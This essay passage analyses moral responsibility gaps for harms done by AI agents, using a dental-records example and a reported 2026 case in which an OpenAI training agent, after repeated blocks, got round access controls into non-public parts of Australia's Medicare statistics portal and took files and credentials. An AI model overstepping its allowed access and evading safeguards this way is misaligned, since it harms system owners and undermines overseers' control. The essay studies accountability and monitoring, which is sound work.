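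A simplified calculation shows where such a threshold could come from. Suppose that when agents have an autonomy of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, nobody in the loop can predict enough to bear more than 0.3 of the responsibility. Two parties can then bear at most 0.6 between them, which leaves at least 0.4 that nobody bears. If each party's maximum share is always 1 minus the autonomy, n parties can cover the whole only if n(1 − autonomy) is at least 1. For two parties, the threshold is an autonomy of 0.5.

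If accountability came in shares of a fixed total, as the fourth condition assumes, this would be the kind of shortfall that (2.2) describes. Tibebu and Shemtaga support that condition partly by appealing to tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Adding up shares makes sense for compensation, but the two heirs are a reason to doubt that it makes sense for blame. If blame has no fixed total, the theorem doesn't establish a gap in accountability, although it may still matter to a court or an insurer that has to divide up a loss.

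### Can there be too much accountability?

Read literally, "does not match" also covers a candidate who is accountable to a *higher* degree than D. Suppose an engineer sends an AI agent to delete a rival's life's work, but because of a typing error it deletes only a duplicate holiday photo. The loss of the photo seems to call for very little blame, but the engineer deserves a lot. It would be perverse to call this a responsibility gap.

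It is simpler to read (2.2) as requiring a shortfall than to remove the mismatch by saying that D rises as soon as people learn what she was trying to do. The word "gap" suggests a shortfall, as does Pettit's phrase, which Da Silva quotes, about "a deficit" in the moral "accounting books". People can blame someone too much, as they might if they treated the practice manager as a poisoner, but that would be a mistake about what is fitting and would not change how accountable she is.

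Having too many responsible people is a different matter. Kiener thinks this usually happens when AI causes harm, and that the real challenge is how to deal with it in practice.

### People who owe an answer

Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this "strict" answerability because it doesn't require fault. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through bad luck. Like all drivers, he had an obligation to guard against accidents, so the parents are entitled to an answer from him even if he did everything right. He might simply acknowledge his part in the death and explain that he took proper care but couldn't prevent it.

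Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to do what it favours. A father who doesn't take his children to the beach today, even for a good reason, has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver's precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe, and they failed. Kiener argues that the next best thing has to include answering to the family. A driver who shrugged and said that the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him would be disrespecting them. Kiener himself says the argument isn't conclusive, and other philosophers hold that people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgment. But the argument explains very well why it would be wrong for the driver to respond that way.

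If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, Kiener's condition could apply to the engineers, testers, compliance officers, alert designers and users, since all of them may have had some obligation to guard against accidents. Many people would then be answerable, provided each also counts as having caused the death.

They may still not be accountable enough. In the dental example, the developer, the deployer and the user might all owe the patient a full answer, while their degrees of accountability remain 4, 3 and 1. Kiener separates answerability from blameworthiness, and says that an answerable person can avoid blame by showing that they took due care. So the 2017 conditions and Kiener's "no gap" claim are compatible, because they are about different kinds of responsibility.

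Answers could still affect the mismatch indirectly. The developer might reveal that she had seen the agent make the same mistake before, which would mean she was always more to blame than a 4. Or the answers might lower D. Kiener says that an answer can help victims see a harm as regrettable rather than as a sign of negligence or disrespect. Perhaps the patient thought the harm called for accountability of degree 10 because she assumed nobody had cared about her safety. If she learns that the people involved had cared and had made small mistakes, 4 might seem about right. But this removes the mismatch only if what she learns warrants the change, and not if the answer merely soothes her.

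If the developer refuses to answer, people could fittingly blame her for that, perhaps severely. But φ would then be her refusal, and the refusal wouldn't make her any more accountable for the allergic reaction.

Daniel Tigard, who also denies that there is a responsibility gap, offers a more forward-looking reply, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call "corrective responsibility". In the dental case, this means that somebody has the job of making sure the agent doesn't merge files on weak evidence again. One can assign that job without deciding how much anybody is to blame, and the next patient will benefit from it. But assigning it doesn't make anyone more accountable for what happened to this patient, even if it seems that somebody should be seriously to blame.

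### A ship that sinks

Da Silva describes a case in which a shortfall in responsibility is supposed to remain even after everyone's share is counted. A ship takes an approved route that is riskier than the alternatives. Its maintenance and checks are routine, if sloppy, and its crew has had training. Defects in the vessel and the crew contribute to a crash, and the ship sinks, killing members of the crew. Da Silva stipulates that, on traditional accounts of responsibility, no individual or combination of individuals is fully responsible for the amount of harm. In the hardest cases he considers, the shortfall remains even when companies and AI systems are included as candidates.

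Luck could explain the remaining shortfall. Perhaps a thousand ships put to sea after equally sloppy checks, and only this one sank. A critic can then reply that bad luck doesn't call for accountability. If a storm destroys a slightly badly built house, it seems fitting to blame the builder for the bad work, and the storm explains the rest. The critic can ask why the ship should be different.

The answer depends on the dispute over moral luck. Suppose a driver glances at the radio for two seconds and kills a family of four. If the deaths make him more blameworthy, his degree rises along with D. If they don't, as Zimmerman would say, one might expect D to be low too once people have thought the case through.

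A lasting mismatch requires that the deaths increase the accountability that is called for without making anybody more accountable. Like the defence of a gap in the drone case, this position needs an argument that events can warrant such a demand. It would also imply that ordinary road accidents involve responsibility gaps. Da Silva could accept this, since he regards gaps as a general moral phenomenon, not one peculiar to technology. He relies on people's "robust intuitions" about such cases. The ship case will convince someone who has those intuitions, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the ship's owners were slightly negligent and very unlucky.

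AI agents could make these cases more common, because they can make the effects of small mistakes larger. A vague instruction to a human assistant usually leads to a question or an hour of wasted work. The same instruction to an agent with access to every patient's file might lead to thousands of wrong prescriptions before anyone notices. The person who gave the instruction was no more careless in the second case, unless they knew how much the agent could do.

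### Filling a gap without removing it

If a mismatch does exist, someone may still be able to do something about it. Da Silva proposes that a responsibility gap should be filled when it meets six conditions:

1. it arises in circumstances that threaten more than trivial harm;
2. it is unavoidable, or there are reasons to allow it to arise;
3. someone can address the harm;
4. addressing the harm would achieve a good that responsibility normally serves, such as compensation or an apology;
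5. there are reasons to call on a particular person to do this;
6. there is no other way to achieve that good.

In the dental case, the software company might meet the fifth condition because it profits from the agent and can easily afford to pay. The sixth condition would not be met for compensation if a public fund had already covered the patient's losses, though the fund couldn't apologise to her on the company's behalf.

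This compensates for the mismatch without removing it. On Da Silva's definition, a person fills a gap when he is *not* fully responsible but carries out functions that a fully responsible person would have carried out. The deployer may pay and apologise as though he were accountable to degree 10, but he is still accountable only to degree 3. That seems acceptable for payments and apologies, which people often make on behalf of others. It is harder to accept for blame, which Da Silva also lists as a function, because resenting the deployer to degree 10 would mean resenting him for a fault he doesn't have.

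Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2015 that a military commander could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. They compared this to a patient who consents to an operation and so takes on some of its risks. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, replies that if the commander is not at fault, blame doesn't fit her, whatever she has declared, and if she is at fault, blame fits her even without the declaration. Similarly, he argues, announcing that you are worthy of hatred doesn't make it fitting to hate you.

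The same reasoning applies to degrees. The deployer can't raise his accountability from 3 to 10 by announcing that he takes full responsibility, although people may admire him for it. Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable this way, even after the harm has happened, but he presents this only as a way to address a gap in answerability, not one in blame.

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* would assign responsibility to people who haven't volunteered for it, based on their earlier control and expected personal benefit. The proposal is for cases where no one seems to be responsible, as in (2.1), but one could extend it to shortfalls by giving the dental software's deployer more responsibility because he controlled the backups and expected to make money.

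Whether that removes the mismatch depends on why those two facts matter. If controlling the backups made him more blameworthy than people had realised, his degree was never really 3, and the rule has only helped people see this. The profit he expected might also make him more blameworthy if it led him to cut corners. But if he was careful and merely hoped to make money, the profit is a reason to send him the bill, not to resent him more.

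## The conditions applied to an AI agent's breach of a health data portal

The dental case is hypothetical, so we can stipulate its facts. In real cases some facts are missing, and people who ask who is to blame may be asking about different things.

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

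### What happened

OpenAI trains its models partly by giving them research questions like those users might ask and expecting them to answer from published statistics. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's explanation that one of these questions was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model working on it was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures, found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and searched technical information and source code there for them.

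In *Press conference* (2026), held in New York, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had set the model to work on 18 June, and that the model had met repeated blocks before finding a way round them. By then it was early on 19 June in Australia. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon.

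As far as anyone knows, the direct harm was small. The agent retrieved aggregate statistics, internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI first said by email that it had no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, but later listed them among the things the agent retrieved. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as containing private information, but Albanese said that its contents were not sensitive. The government probably knows better what its own portal contains, but it also had a reason to reassure people.

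### Choosing φ

The 2017 conditions can't be applied to "the Medicare incident" as a whole, because φ has to be some particular action or outcome. There are at least three to choose from:

- the breach, in which the agent got into non-public parts of the portal;
- the deployment, which was OpenAI's decision to let this model work on the live internet with reduced safeguards and the monitoring it had at the time;
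- the late notice, which was OpenAI's failure to tell the government before 10 September.

The agent selected the action that led to the breach, but people, not necessarily the same ones, made the decisions behind the deployment and most of the delay in giving notice. A researcher who set up the run and left the company in July could be to blame for the deployment but not for the delay. A manager who first heard of the breach in August and held back the report could be to blame only for the delay.

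Public statements tend to conflate the breach, the decision to give the model live internet access and the late email, or to omit one of them. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, saying the agent "scaled the fence", which describes the breach. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises because its models accessed websites without authorisation and because "we" should have handled the response better. That is accurate, since a model broke in and people wrote the late email, but neither part of the apology addresses people's decision to give the model live internet access.

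A proposed change to Australian law would target conduct closer to the deployment. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would have to show that harm occurred, but the company's fault would be its failure to take those steps. This is a sensible way to write a criminal law, because the company controls whether it takes them, but it doesn't settle who is accountable for the breach.

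### Who is accountable for the breach?

It clearly seemed fitting to many people to hold somebody to account, so clause (1) is true, at least at first sight. The degree is harder to judge. Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable", but some of his anger was about the delay and the use of a public mailbox, which have to be set aside here. In November he said the incident's direct implications had been minor. Still, breaking into a government server is wrong even if the intruder finds nothing valuable. On a rough scale of slight, moderate and serious, a moderate degree of accountability seems about right.

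The agent is the most obvious candidate for responsibility because of its causal role, but most philosophers in this debate would exempt it, and nothing in the reports suggests that it understood why it should have stopped. The human candidates are the OpenAI staff who ran the agent or decided what it could access. None of them chose the portal as a target. The question came from a broad collection, so perhaps nobody had read it that day. The staff could therefore say they had no control over the breach and did not foresee it.

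The plea about control is weak, because they could have kept the agent off the live internet. OpenAI has since done this. Smalley and Greig quote its statement that models in these research environments now get web content from stored copies, and that its current monitoring "would have detected" the activity and called staff to review it urgently. The agent was blocked repeatedly before it got in, so a good alarm would have had something to react to. The later change shows that the precaution was available and that OpenAI thought the training could go on with it in place. It doesn't prove that it was careless not to take the precaution before, just as a village may have had no reason to put in a pedestrian crossing until somebody was hurt.

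The plea about foresight is more serious. The staff only needed a reason to think that an agent might get round access controls when it couldn't find an answer. They didn't need to foresee that the website would belong to a government, even though The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. They probably did have reason to expect such behaviour. Officials in the prime minister's department wrote in the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". If he is right, it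 didn't require a new ability that the model's makers could not have known about.

How far OpenAI's staff are to blame depends on what they had seen its agents do before 18 June, which is unclear. If they had already watched agents get round access controls and changed nothing, they knowingly took a risk with other people's computers and are at least moderately to blame for the result. If they had only general warnings, they may be slightly to blame.

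Services Australia is also a candidate, since its portal had a weakness. Kwon, from the company whose agent got in, reasonably advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. But the weakness is better treated as a separate φ from the breach. Someone who leaves a window unlocked may deserve a little blame for that, but very little for the burglary. The agency would deserve more blame if somebody had warned it about the weakness and it had done nothing.

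So clause (2.1), that nobody is a fitting candidate, is probably false. Clause (2.2) is probably false too, but largely because the harm was small. If the agent had taken the same steps and found the medical records of a million people, the breach would seem to call for far more accountability, even though nobody at OpenAI would have been more careless. Whether that would be a mismatch depends on the dispute over moral luck, as it did with the ship that sank.

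### The deployment and the late notice

Lack of control does little to excuse the decision by OpenAI's staff to let the agent act on the internet in this way. The question is whether that decision was wrong, given what they knew.

There was a good reason to train the model, and it isn't wrong in itself to run an experimental system without all its safeguards. A carmaker may test a prototype without airbags on its own track, but testing it on a public road is different, and the live internet is more like the road. The number of runs also matters, because even a very rare kind of failure is likely to happen at least once in billions of runs. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Staff couldn't have known that figure in June, but they must have known roughly how many runs they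 were making.

The monitoring was also poor. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for almost two months. In *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, Forlini (2026) also discusses a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. She reports that OpenAI admitted weak monitoring and alarms had kept it from knowing about that breach at the time. Taking a risk with an experimental system is worse when the developer can't tell whether anything has gone wrong than when it is watching closely.

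A mismatch of degree is less likely for the decision than for the breach. The same fault in the decision makes blame seem called for and makes the people who decided blameworthy. If they turned out to have had excellent reasons to think the risk negligible, they would be less blameworthy, but the decision would also seem to call for less blame. With an outcome such as the breach, the amount of blame that seems called for can differ from how blameworthy people are.

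But the decision may have been several decisions. Perhaps one team gave the model internet access, another removed some safeguards, and a third postponed better alarms, each for a reason that looked sensible on its own. Each person might then be only slightly to blame for an arrangement that was seriously wrong, and the company itself becomes an important candidate for blame. OpenAI is a better candidate than the developer, deployer and user in the dental case would be as a group, because it has a single management that can set rules for all its teams.

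The late notice is easier to judge once one divides up the time. Counting from 19 June in Australia, 83 days passed before OpenAI sent its email. For up to 54 of them nobody in its security team had recorded the breach, and people can't report what they don't know about. Whoever is to blame for that part of the delay is to blame because of the weak monitoring, so it belongs with the deployment. The company then knew for at least 29 days and said nothing to the agency. (It took nine more days for news of the email to reach the prime minister's office, but that delay was the government's.)

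Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more first. That is a good reason to wait a day or two, or to send a short warning and follow it up, but not to wait a month while a government server has a known weakness. Someone who reverses into a neighbour's gate and breaks the lock should tell the neighbour that evening, even without knowing what a new lock costs. The extra time didn't produce a reliable account either, since there are conflicting claims about whether the agent took credentials. If it did, Services Australia could have replaced them sooner if it had been told earlier.

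OpenAI doesn't really defend the delay. It has said it should have shared preliminary findings earlier, and the PM&C officials judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the breach, which Kwon agreed might otherwise have gone undiscovered. The company also promised to "take accountability", partly by helping Australia work out how AI developers and governments should handle such incidents. That work is useful, and sending Kwon to Sydney gave Australians someone to question, but neither changes how much OpenAI is to blame for the 29-day delay.

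It isn't clear who decided to wait, but that is only blurring and not a gap.

### The verdicts

In this table, (?) marks a judgement that depends on missing facts.

| | The breach | The deployment | The late notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it seem fitting to hold someone to account (1)? | Yes | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable (?) | Yes |
| To what degree (D)? | Moderate (?) | Moderate (?) | Moderate (?) |
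| Main candidates | Staff who ran the agent or set its limits (?); OpenAI; the agent | Whoever approved the arrangement (?); OpenAI | Whoever decided to wait (?); OpenAI |
| Excuses and exemptions | Staff did not foresee it (?); the agent is exempt | Staff had good reason to think the risk small (?) | OpenAI wanted fuller facts, which is a weak excuse |
| Is nobody a fitting candidate (2.1)? | Probably not (?) | No, if the risk was unreasonable (?) | No |
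| Do the degrees fail to match (2.2)? | Probably not (?) | Probably not (?) | No |
| Is there a responsibility gap? | Probably not (?) | Probably not (?) | No |

To judge responsibility for the breach, we still need to know what OpenAI had already seen its agents do, which staff set the agent's limits, and exactly what the agent took. For the deployment, we need to know who approved the arrangement, which safeguards were absent, and what the people involved thought the risk was. A greater degree of responsibility would be fitting for the late notice if someone else had used the weakness during those 29 days. But that wouldn't create a responsibility gap, because the people who knew they were delaying would be responsible for a more serious failing.

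The verdict on deployment is more certain than its question marks suggest. If the risk was unreasonable, somebody is to blame for taking it, unless the fault was spread so thinly that not even the company is a match. If the risk was reasonable, the decision doesn't call for blame and nobody is to blame for it. The breach allows a third possibility, in which everyone acted reasonably but it still seems that somebody should answer for the breach.

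### If no similar failure had been on record

This may describe the actual case, since it is unclear what OpenAI had on record by 18 June. It mainly affects how clause (2.1) applies to the breach, because it strengthens the excuse that staff could not have foreseen the breach.

How much the empty record strengthens the excuse depends on why it was empty, because an empty record is good evidence of safety only if someone has been looking for incidents. When news broke in July that an OpenAI agent had hacked a start-up, reports described an "unprecedented incident", a phrase that appears in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*. By then an OpenAI agent had already broken into the Medicare portal, and nobody at the company knew.

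If OpenAI had monitored every run closely for years and no agent had ever tried to get round a block, staff would have a much better excuse, although they could still have limited what an experimental agent could reach. If they had done that too, (2.1) might well be true. There would be a responsibility gap only if (1) also remained true, which raises the same dispute as the heating explosion. None of this would affect the late notice, since OpenAI's security team would still have known about the breach by 12 August.

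### If a user had given a reckless instruction

Now suppose the agent was a public product, and a customer told it to get the spending figures by any means necessary. This adds a person who may be accountable for the breach, and makes (2.1) false even if everyone at OpenAI had a complete excuse. If she knew the agent could break into websites, she may be accountable to the full degree D, and then (2.2) is false too.

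She is in a better position if she didn't know this. "Don't come back without the numbers" is an ordinary instruction to a research assistant, who will take it to mean that they should search thoroughly. It is reckless only when given to something that might take it literally and has the skills to act on it. If the company hadn't warned its customers of that danger, giving the instruction would be a small fault with a large effect, and (2.2) would be harder to rule out.

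Her recklessness wouldn't excuse OpenAI, because a company that sells an agent to the public has to expect some foolish instructions. The deployment would also be a different decision from the real one, because OpenAI would be releasing the agent to customers, which calls for its own judgement about risk.

### If several firms had supplied the parts

In the real case, OpenAI built the model, ran it and set the task, so it is a candidate in every column of the table. Suppose instead that one firm trained the model, a second supplied its web browsing tool, a third wrote the software that kept it working until it had an answer, and a fourth ran the combination. Each firm tested its own part and found nothing wrong. The danger came from combining a resourceful model with software that never let it stop before it had an answer.

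This mainly affects (2.2). The breach seems to call for as much accountability as before, but each firm may now be only slightly to blame, and four firms that merely bought and sold components are not a single agent that could be accountable for the whole. The fourth firm is the best candidate for a higher degree of accountability, because only it could test the parts together. If it skipped that test, its fault may be serious enough to match D. If it ran a sensible test and the agent behaved well, there could well be a mismatch.

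The firms involved could also have partial excuses for the late notice. The firm with records of the agent's actions might not know whose server the agent had entered, and a firm that did know might reasonably believe that another had already told the owner. The officials at PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. If such a rule named the firm that had to report, that firm could no longer excuse its silence by saying it thought someone else would report the incident.
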